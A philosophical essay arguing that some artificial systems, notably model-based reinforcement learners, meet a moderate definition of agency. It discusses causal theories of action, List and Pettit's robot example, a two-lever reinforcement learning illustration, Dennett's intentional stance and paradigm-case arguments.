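# Whether Artificial Systems Count as Agents under a Moderate Definition of Agency

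## What counts as an agent: broad, moderate and demanding definitions

In philosophy, an agent is something with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers have mostly applied the idea to human beings, but engineers now use the word for software too. Whether software qualifies depends on what acting requires. The broadest definitions count almost anything that has effects as an agent. The most demanding ones require an agent to reflect on its own motives and govern itself, a standard that small children hardly meet. A moderate definition requires an agent to represent its surroundings, have goals, and act on its surroundings because of those representations and goals. No one disputes that human beings meet this definition, and some artificial systems may meet it too.

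Suppose an engineer gives a program a failing test and asks it to fix the code. The program chooses which files to read, runs the test, edits the function that looks faulty, and tries a different edit if the test still fails. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people still set most of the goals of such systems, much as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, while the systems have latitude over sub-goals and plans. It is therefore unclear whether the program repaired the code or the engineer repaired it with an elaborate tool. The same question arises for a system that books trips. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives clicking a button in a user interface on behalf of the user as an example of an AI agent's action. When that click buys an airline ticket, the system has clearly contributed something, but it is unclear whether its contribution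 is an act.

Part of the difficulty is terminology. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), which reviews the philosophical literature for software engineers, warns that "agency" in philosophy means something rather different from "agentic" in software engineering.

### Doing something and having something happen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry distinguishes the mere activity of non-living things, such as a fire burning a log, from what animals do, such as ants building a nest. It also sets apart what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising an arm if we take away the fact that the arm goes up. A sleeping person's arm can also go up because somebody tickles them, but in that case the person has not done anything.

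Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) compare a person telling someone that it is time to go with an alarm clock ringing to signal the same thing. On the usual account, mental states produce the speaker's words, while a chain of material causes is enough to explain the ringing.

The relevant mental states are intentional states, meaning states that are about something. A belief that the flight leaves at nine is about the flight, and a desire to be in Lisbon is about Lisbon. "Intentional" in this technical sense does not mean "on purpose". An intention to take the flight is an intentional state, but so is the belief that it leaves at nine, which nobody holds on purpose. Much of the dispute over whether machines can act concerns whether they have internal states that are about anything.

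### Causal influence, and systems that perceive and act

The broadest definition equates agency with causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry says that in this sense agency is "virtually everywhere", since things that enter into causal relations act on each other. Both the code-repairing program and the engineer's keyboard are agents by this definition. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist less than a day after its release, and the Volkswagen software that manipulated car emissions. Both had an independent causal impact on the world, but if that is enough to make them agents, then every interactive system is an agent.

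Computer scientists usually require somewhat more. In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They define AI itself as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions" (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) recounts how they sort agents into five kinds by sophistication, all of which meet their definition. The lowest kind, the simple reflex agent, applies a fixed rule to its current input, and the usual example is a thermostat. The next kind adds an internal model of the world, followed by agents that hold a goal, agents that rank outcomes by utility, and agents that learn.

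Under a broad definition, a system is an agent if it takes in information and responds in a way that serves some goal, whatever goes on inside it. The goal need not exist inside the system. A motion-sensitive light switch saves people from having to find their way in the dark, but that purpose may exist only in the minds of its makers and buyers. Chai and Railton use this kind of switch and the single nerve cell as examples of the bare minimum of agency, because each has a fixed set of responses to outside stimuli and people do not credit either with much agency.

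Engineers have decent reasons for using the word "agent" loosely. The textbook definition lets them describe a reflex rule and a planner in the same terms, and Chai and Railton note that definitions of agency vary with their purposes. Problems arise when people treat the label as a discovery about the machine. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes the term "agenticness" for the agent-like attributes of AI systems, to leave the philosophical concept unchanged.

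*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than the ones people apply to humans. It adopts a criterion from Kenton and colleagues (2023), who define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing what to do) if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world differently. The light switch presumably fails, since it would go on closing the same circuit whatever the circuit did. A code-repairing program might well pass, because if edits to one file stopped affecting the test, it would probably try another file. This criterion is stricter than broad definitions of agency, but it doesn't specify what inside the system does the adapting, which is what philosophers of action have mostly cared about.

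### The standard conception and the causal theory

Contemporary analytic work on action goes back largely to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Despite many disagreements, both held that one has to explain action through intentional action, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. These two claims now form the standard conception of action.

The doctrine allows for unintentional actions. Someone comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event is intentional under another description, turning on the light. On a rival way of counting actions, alerting the burglar is a separate action, and it counts as an action because an intentional one generated it. If she had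 tripped and fallen against the switch, nothing would have been intentional and she would not have acted at all.

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that one answers the question, in this sense, by giving the agent's reasons for acting. Anscombe and the early Davidson both thought of those reasons as premises of a practical syllogism. One premise gives the goal, and the other gives the agent's view of how to reach it. For example, a traveller wants to be in Lisbon by noon, thinks the nine o'clock flight will get her there, and books it.

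One can accept this conception and reject the causal theory of action, though the two are easily confused, especially because the causal theory is also called "the standard theory". The conception leaves open what makes an action intentional. According to the causal theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a belief and a desire that make sense of it, cause it in the right way.

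Davidson's argument for bringing in causes also applies to machines. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip reasonable, yet he may have gone for the haircut and not for the soda. Davidson explains this by saying that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused the trip, and the desire for soda did not.

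Some opponents reply that facts about what Larry would have done in other circumstances settle the matter, such as whether he would have gone if Gus had run out of soda. They say these facts do not depend on mental causes. Anscombe's followers appeal instead to the special knowledge that agents have of what they are doing. The causal theory also has a well-known problem, which Davidson helped to identify. In one example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man hanging on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. A fitting belief and desire caused the fitting movement, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. Philosophers have tried to solve this by requiring, among other things, that the mental states keep guiding the movement while it happens, or that the movement be sensitive to changes in the situation,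 but the problem has persisted.

Under the moderate definition, a system must act because of its representations and goals. A repair program might store an accurate description of a bug in one file and the target "all tests pass" in another, but pick its edits with a random-number generator. It would have something like a representation and something like a goal, but it would not be acting on either.

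Whether machines count as agents under the standard conception depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency finds no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems if successful prediction is the only test. Realists require the right internal states with the right content, and on their view it is far from obvious whether artificial systems qualify. Davidson held that having beliefs and desires requires competence in a language, and so thought that only human beings have them.

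### Reflection and self-government

Some philosophers think an account of agency needs more than beliefs, desires and intentions. Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. A smoker who wants a cigarette can also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called this desire about a desire a second-order desire. David Velleman (1992) went further, arguing that if people can disown the attitudes that cause their movements, then an agent does not take part in a movement just because those attitudes cause it, and the causal theory describes defective actions at best. Michael Bratman thought the missing element was self-governing policies, which specify the desires that a person will treat as reasons when deliberating.

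Under a demanding definition, a system is an agent only if it also reflects on its motives, governs itself or answers for what it does. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a symposium at which the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre counted self-directedness among the core dimensions of agency and held that current AI systems lack it because their goals come from outside. The code-repairing program fails that standard because the engineer gives it its task.

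Frankfurt's work is an odd source of support for such a definition, since he was distinguishing persons from *other agents*, and on his terms some agents never reflect on anything. Alfred Mele (2003) argued more generally, in reply to Velleman, that someone who acts on a motive he disowns still takes part in the action, though in a defective way, and that a theory of intentional action can succeed without being a theory of the finest human action. Mele seems right, and his reply is a good reason to treat self-government as something that some agents have rather than as part of the definition of an agent.

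### Two notions that draw no line among machines

Longin found in 2020 that existing definitions of agency do not separate artificial systems into agents and non-agents. His "narrow" notion of agency is Davidson's causal theory, which he takes to require internal intentionality. A system has this if its states are about things because of how the system itself works, not because a programmer or an observer supplies the meaning. He concludes that systems that follow hand-written rules, systems that learn from data, and hybrids of the two all lack it, so no artificial system is an agent in the narrow sense. He adds that the narrow notion does not fit even people well, because much of their daily behaviour is automatic.

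Longin's "broad" notion comes from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), who define an agent as an individual that is distinct from its environment, actively regulates its interaction with that environment, and does so according to its own norms. Longin concludes that every AI system is an agent by this definition. The broad and narrow notions therefore both classify a diagnostic program and a humanoid robot alike, though most people would say that their capacities differ. He proposes a notion between the two, which requires a system to register objects it has encountered, keep track of them, and link their movements to goals. Few existing systems did this when he wrote.

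The gap Longin describes is real, but both halves of his argument are weaker than he suggests. His verdict on the narrow notion relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that following rules for manipulating symbols does not produce understanding. Anyone who rejects Searle's conclusion, or who agrees with Dennett about belief, need not accept that all machines fail to meet the narrow notion. Longin also says that AI systems trivially satisfy the broad notion's condition on norms because people program them to pursue a goal. But by his own account the system must generate its norms itself, and a programmed goal looks like the opposite of that. He also acknowledges that Barandiaran and colleagues are themselves sceptical about machines. His diagnosis works better if Russell and Norvig's definition replaces theirs, because it does include nearly all AI systems.

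"Moderate" is a convenient label for the family of views between the broad and demanding definitions, not a settled term. Longin writes of a "middle ground". List speaks of an intentional agent, an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires. He does commend a set of conditions as neither too weak nor unrealistically demanding, but those are his conditions for free will, of which intentional agency is only one. At the symposium covered in Facal's report, Dominic Martin proposed three elements: representations of the world, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act in light of the two. This is nearly word for word the moderate definition, but the report describes it as a "broad conception". The classification of Davidson's theory also varies. Longin puts it at the strict extreme, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia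 of Philosophy entry on agency treats it as the central case, with autonomous agency above it and agency without mental representations below. The conditions an author states are therefore a safer guide than the label.

### Why the definitions do not form one scale

Longin places his broad and narrow notions of agency at the two ends of a scale, with other sets of criteria between them. This works only if everything that counts as an agent under a stricter definition also counts as one under every looser definition.

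Neither the biological nor the moderate definition of agency is simply the stricter of the two, because each seems to include some things that the other excludes. Barandiaran and colleagues count organisms as simple as bacteria as agents, because a bacterium keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings, and it needs no mental representation of a goal to do this. On the same account, existing artificial systems do not reach even minimal agency. *Transforming Agency* (2024) asks what transformers, the neural networks behind language models, are "if not agents". A moderate definition, which requires representations, gives the reverse result if, as seems likely, bacteria have no representations and some programs do.

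Authors classify the biological account differently depending on what they apply it to. Longin puts it at the permissive end of his scale, where even a single cell can be an agent. Fourie, who lays out a spectrum of views on whether technology can be an agent, puts accounts of this type at the opposite end from the permissive ones. Both placements are correct, because Longin was considering living cells and Fourie machines.

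## The moderate definition and the argument that some machines meet it

The moderate definition has three conditions: representations of how things are, goals or preferences, and behaviour that the two produce together. List calls the representations beliefs and the goals or preferences desires. A desire, as he uses the word, can be a representation of a state of affairs to bring about, a ranking of such states, or an assignment of utilities (numbers for how good each would be) to them. A delivery robot's map would be a belief in this sense and its destination a desire, whether or not the robot feels anything about getting there.

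List had already used a similar definition in *Group Agency* (2011), which he and Philip Pettit wrote to argue that companies, churches and governments can be agents in their own right. They define an agent as a system with some way of turning representations and motivations into actions. Because a company has no brain, they had to identify its beliefs and desires by what those states do and leave open what they consist of. This approach, called functionalism, allows the same definition to cover machines. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit's model is broader than the usual belief-desire model, in which an agent recognises that it wants something, has a belief about the best way to get it, and deliberates from there to action. List and Pettit hold that a robot can meet their requirements.

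Dominic Martin's May 2026 version of the definition, as Facal reports it, refers to motivational states where List refers to desires. Martin's wording seems better for machines, since it is odd to say that a robot desires anything. Martin added that the threshold for agency may be lower than people often assume.

The hardest condition to check is that representations and goals produce the behaviour. List offers a useful test from his account of free will. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in other, similar circumstances. For example, when List votes "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote that way makes the difference to his arm going up. In a machine, an engineer can alter a stored representation or goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

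### A robot that sets objects upright

List and Pettit's example of a very simple agent is a robot that stands objects up, which Pettit (2023) describes again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot works on a flat surface, such as a table top, with glasses, cups and bottles on it. Its receptors continually scan the objects to determine whether each is upright or on its side. When it detects a bottle on its side, it moves to it on its wheels, grips it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

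The robot represents where the objects are and which have fallen over, and its goal is for them to be upright. What it registers about a particular bottle shapes its movement throughout. Pettit does not require the representations to take any particular form.

He mentions two ways the robot can fail. It may get an object's position wrong under certain lighting, which is an epistemic failure. It may also knock a bottle near the table's edge onto the floor while trying to stand it up, which is a practical failure and can happen even if the robot has registered the bottle's position correctly.

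These errors are better evidence of representations and goals than the successes are. Suppose the robot closes its gripper on empty air ten centimetres to the left of a bottle, using the same movement that would have lifted a bottle there. The natural explanation is that the robot was carrying out its task with a false representation of where the bottle was. Better lighting would correct this error, but it would not help a robot that locates the bottle correctly but knocks it off the table.

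Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun. He finds it implausible that the sunflower is an agent, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle, while the robot pursues its goal across many arrangements of objects. He relies on intuition about which variations are significant, and doesn't say exactly how much variation a system must handle. This vagueness matters most for very simple devices such as thermostats.

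Pettit makes a related point about people on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning. They act together and succeed, and each of them is an agent, but he denies that the group is one. Nothing about the group's organisation determines what it would have done had there been a life raft. On his account, one impressive performance is therefore not enough for agency, and the system must also have a settled way of adjusting to other situations, including ones that never arise.

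### The argument and its premises

The argument that some machines are agents is short:

1. Anything that has representations and goals, and acts because of them, is an agent.
2. Some artificial systems have representations and goals, and act because of them.
3. Therefore, some artificial systems are agents.

If words like "representation" have the same sense in both premises, the conclusion follows, and anyone who rejects it has to reject the premise about agency or the premise about machines. If a representation is any internal state that varies with the surroundings, machines obviously have representations, but it is doubtful that having them contributes much to agency. If a representation has to be the kind of belief adult humans have, the premise about agency is very plausible but the premise about machines is not. The robot example suggests a reading between the two, on which a representation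 is a state that can be wrong and that guides behaviour towards a goal even when it is wrong.

The premise about agency is partly a proposal about how to use a word, and such a proposal can leave out something important. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, starts from conditions much like the moderate ones and asks what else an intentional agent needs. She imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly towards it despite abundant evidence that it can't get past a barrier. The bee has no desire for the nectar, because detecting it triggers the flight directly. O'Brien concludes that an intentional agent needs some flexibility when it meets obstacles, the ability to revise its information rationally, and desires or something like them.

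The moderate definition already includes most of this, at least if we interpret it as Pettit does. But O'Brien suggests that an agent also needs some independence from the desires that its biology or designer gave it, and must itself control its behaviour. Otherwise, she says, it seems to be a "site" of causal processes rather than a source of them. Her test case is a computer with a desire-like state supplied by its designer. In a certain informational state, the computer has an 80% chance of suppressing the desire-like state and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer directly determines what happens, but it is still unclear that the computer itself controls anything.

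The example seems to me to count more against the independence condition than against the computer. Randomness reduces the designer's control without making the computer any more of an agent, so this kind of independence can't be what was missing. The condition about control raises a harder problem, but the causal theory of human action faces it too. Critics object that if a person's action consists of mental events causing bodily movements, the theory leaves out the person. Defenders reply that the mental events are the person's own and keep guiding the movement as it unfolds. They could say the same about a machine, though some of them also appeal to a richer psychology than "belief-like" and "desire-like" states, and a simple machine may well lack that psychology.

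List defends the premise about machines partly by quoting Russell and Norvig's remark that AI systems perceive their environment, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The remark shows how engineers describe their systems, which is rather weak evidence about what is inside them. List gives a better answer to the objection that AI systems are merely mechanisms. Humans are also biophysical systems in which neurons fire, yet we still need beliefs and goals to explain why people vote as they do or turn up for work. Computers can likewise be described as electricity flowing through chips or as running applications, and no software engineer could do without the higher-level description. A low-level description of a system therefore does not make it false to describe the system as an agent.

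This reply does not show that any particular machine is an agent. A weather simulation also has several levels of description, but no agent at any of them. Supporting the premise requires looking at how particular systems choose what to do.

### Reinforcement learning and the two levers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards that depend on the results of its outputs. Supervised learning instead uses examples with correct answers. Computer scientists routinely call reinforcement learning systems "agents", and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the practice. He grants that both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its value as a means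 to something later. The system's outputs affect its subsequent inputs, and it learns to exploit this. For example, it might learn to walk through a door that brings no reward itself because there is a large reward in the next room.

Butlin holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because they have this sensitivity, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. Clémence Bergerot was more guarded at the symposium that Facal reports. She found rudimentary forms of agency in reinforcement learning, limited by the fact that designers specify the goals. The moderate definition, however, sets no condition on where a system's goals come from.

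Reinforcement learning systems choose their actions in different ways, however, and the difference matters for the moderate definition. A system can store an estimated value for each action in each situation and pick the action with the highest value. It can also learn a world model, a representation of how its environment works. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a system can run such a model forward to search for good sequences of actions without performing them. The model also helps the system work out which past actions mattered for a reward without trying the alternatives.

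In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung relates this to a distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. A goal-directed system separately represents what each action leads to and how valuable each outcome is, and uses the two together. A habitual system learns the values of the actions themselves, without explicitly representing the outcomes that made them valuable.

Suppose there are two levers. The left lever leads to outcome A, which is worth 10, and the right lever leads to outcome B, which is worth 6. A system with a model calculates the value of each lever as

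$$Q(\text{lever}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{lever}) \, V(s)$$

Here $P(s \mid \text{lever})$ is the probability that the lever leads to outcome $s$, and $V(s)$ is the current value of that outcome. Each lever leads to its outcome with certainty, so the left lever has a value of 10 and the right lever has a value of 6. A system under habitual control has stored these two numbers after many trials. Both systems pull the left lever every time, so an observer could not tell them apart.

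Now suppose that A becomes worthless and that both systems encounter this away from the levers, perhaps because someone hands them A directly. The system with a model changes $V(A)$ from 10 to 0. The left lever's value is now 0, so the system pulls the right lever at its next opportunity, even though it has not pulled the left lever since A became worthless.

The habitual system has no entry for A that it could change. Its entry for the left lever still reads 10, so it pulls that lever again and receives nothing. A common learning rule then moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward it received:

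$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a reward $r$ of 0, the stored value falls to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. The system needs five unrewarded pulls before the left lever's value falls below 6 and it switches to the right one. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would need only one. The important difference is that the habitual system, whatever its learning rate, has to pull the lever at least once to find out that pulling it is no longer worthwhile, whereas the other system can work this out from what it has already learned.

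A system with a model still has to relearn some things. If somebody rewired the levers so that the left one led to B, the system with the model would also have to discover this, by pulling a lever or in some other way.

The system with a model fits the moderate definition almost exactly. It has a representation of how things are (which lever leads where), a ranking of outcomes, and a procedure that uses both to choose an action. It also passes the test of whether altering an internal state changes its behaviour to match.

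The habitual system is a less clear case. Its stored value of 10 for the left lever doesn't represent what the lever does or what is good about the result. Dung grants that such a system still shows preferences between states of the world, but List defines desires as representations or rankings of states of affairs, and this system ranks only actions. The premise about machines is therefore safest when limited to systems with models. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats a similar ability as the essential property of agency in both natural and artificial systems. On its account, an agent can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, meaning models of what would happen if it did one thing or another.

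### Whether goal-directed control is acting for reasons

The standard conception ties action closely to acting for reasons, so the argument would be stronger if machines could act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, claims that systems that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something that we may reasonably call action for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, these systems choose actions using representations of which states would follow, how probable those states are, and how valuable they are. They therefore represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. In the lever example, the fact that the right lever leads to B counts in favour of pulling it once A is worthless, and the system pulls it because it represents that fact.

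Dung replies that this amounts only to goal-directed control, and that philosophers often mean something more demanding by acting for reasons. The human brain calculates the outcomes of possible movements using motor representations that people can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, behaviour driven by these calculations might count as intentional action. Dung thinks reasons must be, or be represented by, mental states of the system as a whole.

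He proposes two conditions that are together sufficient. The first is that the system has beliefs, meaning informational states that have some internal structure, combine flexibly with one another and with different motives, and adjust to new evidence. The second is that it can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He thinks some present or near-future model-based reinforcement learning systems might have such beliefs. He leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons without reflecting on them.

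Dung's reply is right about how many philosophers use the word "reasons", but it barely weakens the argument about agency. The moderate definition requires a system to act because of its representations and goals, and a system with goal-directed control clearly does that. A demanding definition would require it to reflect on its reasons too. O'Brien's example of a hungry cat shows how much that requirement would exclude. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog approaching, so it retreats and waits for the dog to move off. O'Brien supposes that the cat cannot treat the dog as a reason to retreat or judge that continuing would be a mistake. She still thinks a useful category of intentional agents includes both the cat and adult humans.

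The example of motor representations raises a different problem, because it suggests that part of an agent can exercise goal-directed control without being an agent itself. When someone reaches for a cup, we say that the person reached for it, not that her motor system did. A planning component inside a larger program might have the same status. If so, we have to apply the three conditions to the whole system whose behaviour we want to explain, not to its planning component.

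### Prediction and inner states as evidence

The lever example stipulates what each system has inside it. With a real machine, someone has to find this out, and philosophers disagree about what they would be finding. The disagreement goes back to Dennett's intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes this as treating an object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about the wiring of the robot on the table can still predict that it will go to a fallen bottle, if they know what the robot is for and can see that the bottle is within range of its receptors.

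As List explains, Dennett counts a thing as an intentional system if the intentional stance yields plenty of useful predictions about it. On this view, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and goals. Not everything qualifies. Dung, who accepts Dennett's approach for goals in a minimal sense, points out that ascribing the goal of calculating correctly to a pocket calculator adds nothing to our predictions. By contrast, a chess program is sometimes easier to understand if we suppose that its goal is to capture the opponent's queen. He adds that goals in this minimal sense consist of objective patterns of behaviour, so they do not exist only relative to an interpreter.

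List thinks many people will still find Dennett's criterion too dependent on interpretation, so he revises it. He treats a system's capacities as real features of the system, and successful explanation from the intentional stance as evidence of them. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive, though having one is not the same as being able to drive. Similarly, our success in explaining physical systems by assuming gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List considers the evidence of agency especially strong when we cannot adequately explain a system's behaviour without the intentional stance.

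The two views differ less in practice than they first appear to. Before A lost its value, the description "it wants A and believes that the left lever leads to A" would have predicted the behavior of both lever systems perfectly. Afterward, it would have failed for the habitual system. A follower of Dennett who tested the systems in enough situations would therefore discover much of what a realist hopes to find by looking inside them.

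Realists and Dennett can still disagree about the same system. Suppose each of the two outcomes can only take whole-number values from 0 to 10. An engineer could then write a table that lists the correct lever for each of the 121 possible pairs of values. A system that looked up its choice in this table would respond to every change of value exactly as the system with a model does. A realist would say that it has no representation of which lever leads where. Dennett would count it as an intentional system if treating it as one gave useful enough predictions. Rewiring the levers would reveal the difference between the two systems, because the one with the table cannot relearn, but the engineer could respond with a larger table. In richer environments the number of entries soon becomes unmanageable, which is why flexible behaviour is usually good evidence of a model.

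Shea points out in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that the realist view also has a consequence for the premise about agency. On views inspired by Dennett, having representations and goals is a matter of showing a certain pattern of behaviour, so a system must behave fairly coherently to have them at all. If they are real internal states, however, a system could have any number of them and still act in a self-undermining way. If the robot had a second goal of laying bottles flat, and alternated between its two goals every minute, it would represent the bottles accurately and carry out each movement perfectly but keep undoing its own work.

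Shea's human example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants her friends' respect. She has to weigh the two desires in a fairly stable way to achieve much of either. He concludes that realist accounts should also require coherence and mechanisms that produce it. Since substantial incoherence is normal in people, he treats coherence as a matter of degree. The requirement seems sensible for anyone who interprets the moderate definition as List does, and it would not exclude the original robot, which has only one goal.

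Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a reference frame, because the properties that Barandiaran and colleagues consider essential to agency themselves depend on one. One of these properties is being distinct from an environment. We could draw the boundary of the upright-setting robot around the whole machine, or only around its controller, in which case the wheels and gripper would belong to the environment. A realist can accept this, since a train is real even though its speed depends on a frame of reference. But anyone who claims that a machine is an agent then has to specify the boundary between the machine and its environment.

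## Humans as the paradigm case of agency

We can agree that a human being acts without deciding exactly where she ends and her surroundings begin. Ferrero observes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that philosophers generally agree that normally developed human beings have agency, unless they doubt that anything has it. They disagree about plants, robots and companies. Human beings are therefore the paradigm case of agency, the undisputed example that philosophers use to explain the concept and test definitions of it.

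The implications for machines are less obvious. Suppose a robot behaves in a kitchen just as a good human cook would. It checks the soup, adds salt, and changes the menu when it finds there is no cream. It has processors and motors where a cook has a brain and muscles, and it never gets hungry. Whether these differences count against its being an agent depends on which of at least four roles the human example plays.

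### Four roles for a paradigm

The most modest role of the human case is to test definitions of agency. Any definition that does not count human beings as agents is wrong. Longin applied this test when he complained that his narrow notion of agency does not fit people well.

Philosophers once hoped to answer sceptics who doubt that a class has any members, and to do it just by pointing to clear instances. The encyclopedia entry *Paradigm-Case Argument* describes this strategy, which Antony Flew used to defend free will. His example, recounted in The Information Philosopher's *The Paradigm-Case Argument*, was a man who marries the woman he wants to marry, under no social pressure. If people use the expression "free will" for cases like this, it seems perverse to say that nobody has free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* likens such denials to arguing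 that Picasso's cubist paintings are not cubist because they contain no exact cubes.

The argument soon acquired a bad reputation. In *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, Watkins (1957) attacked attempts to settle perennial philosophical problems by appealing to the ordinary uses of words. Hanfling reports that detractors dismiss an argument merely for being of this type. They dispute the claim that facts about language guarantee that the paradigm cases exist. For example, people once learned the word "witch" by having particular women pointed out to them, though none of those women were witches.

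We can test a definition of agency without that step, as long as we are more confident that people act than that any particular definition is correct. Flew and his critics were not discussing artificial agents, so this application is a reconstruction. The test does not directly settle whether the robot cook is an agent, because a definition that includes the robot and one that excludes it can both count every human being as an agent.

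A paradigm can also be a prototype, meaning a central example that other cases resemble to varying degrees. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat many everyday categories this way, rating a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. If agency has the same structure, an adult carrying out a plan is at the centre and a cat stalking a pigeon is some way out. The robot cook is close to the centre in its behaviour and far from it in its body, and the idea of a prototype does not determine how much weight behaviour and body should each have.

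But a poor example of a category can still be a full member of it, as a penguin is still a bird. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983) that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though they know both are odd. Likewise, the robot might be fully an agent even if people find it a strange example of one. This argument is also a reconstruction, since these psychologists were studying birds, furniture and numbers rather than agents.

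Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave examples another role in the theories of reference they developed around 1970. On their view, people can use samples to fix what a word refers to before anyone knows what the samples are made of. "Gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, which turned out to be the element with atomic number 79. Iron pyrites looks like gold but has a different nature, so it was never gold, even when people mistook it for gold.

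If "agent" works like "gold", the robot's behaviour is only a clue to whether it is an agent. We would have to find out what underlies human action and then check whether the robot has it. *Agency as a functional kind* identifies this underlying nature with the ability to model what one's actions would lead to, which a machine could have. If it were a metabolism instead, the robot would resemble an agent without being one. A follower of Dennett might accept a robot that looked up every movement in an enormous table as an agent, but on the sample view, we would have to examine the table before deciding.

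Applying this view to agency is again a reconstruction, and a riskier one. Kripke and Putnam wrote mainly about substances and species. A human adult is a planner, a mammal and a speaker of a language, and pointing at her does not show which of these natures matters. Adding infants and cats to the samples would rule out language, but the choice of samples would then largely define agency. Actions may also have no hidden nature in common.

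Finally, we can explain other kinds of action in terms of human intentional action. The standard conception does this, so it counts alerting the burglar as an action only because of its relation to turning on the light. On this approach, the robot's stirring counts as an act if we can explain it in the same terms as human intentional action, or in a simplified version of those terms.

John Hyman reverses this order, as *On Action and Integration* (2025) explains. He starts with action in general, which he defines as a substance (a persisting thing, in philosophers' usage) causing a change. He then identifies human actions as those that result from the integrated operations of our cognitive and motor systems. By his general definition, both the robot and the stove act when they heat the soup. The more interesting question on his account is whether the robot has anything corresponding to this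 integration.

### The subtraction argument

One way to generalize from human agency is to remove features of human action one at a time and see whether what remains is still action. Ferrero does this with raising an arm and crossing the street, which are bodily movements that affect the world and aim at something the person has not yet achieved. He doubts that all of these features are essential. A sailor who lets the wind carry the boat while watching for trouble exercises agency without intervening. A person on an aimless stroll has no distant goal, because she succeeds at strolling with every step. People also direct their own attention and reasoning, which may involve no movement. Ferrero retains only some kind of purposiveness as necessary.

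The subtraction argument applies this method to reflection on one's motives and to responsibility. If either were part of what it is to act, nothing could act without it. But infants, people acting from habit and people acting under compulsion all act while lacking one or the other. So reflection and responsibility accompany human agency but are not part of what it is to act. O'Brien points out that philosophers already assume something similar when they ask what makes an agent autonomous, free or morally responsible, since the question presupposes that some agents, such as children and adults acting under duress, are not.

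In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie groups an infant reaching for a toy with a bird building a nest and a zebra grazing. Many people would call all three behaviors purposeful, though they may not be intentional in a sense that involves reasons or practical reasoning. The infant is the best human example of this because it does not yet have a capacity for reflection, rather than having one and not using it.

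The argument needs an infant who adjusts her reach when a toy moves but cannot yet wonder whether she ought to have it. A newborn is too young, because her grip on a finger is a reflex. O'Brien describes a hungry child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, realises that the apple is her friend's, and decides to leave it. That child is too old for the argument, because she already treats something as a reason and knows that others could criticise her.

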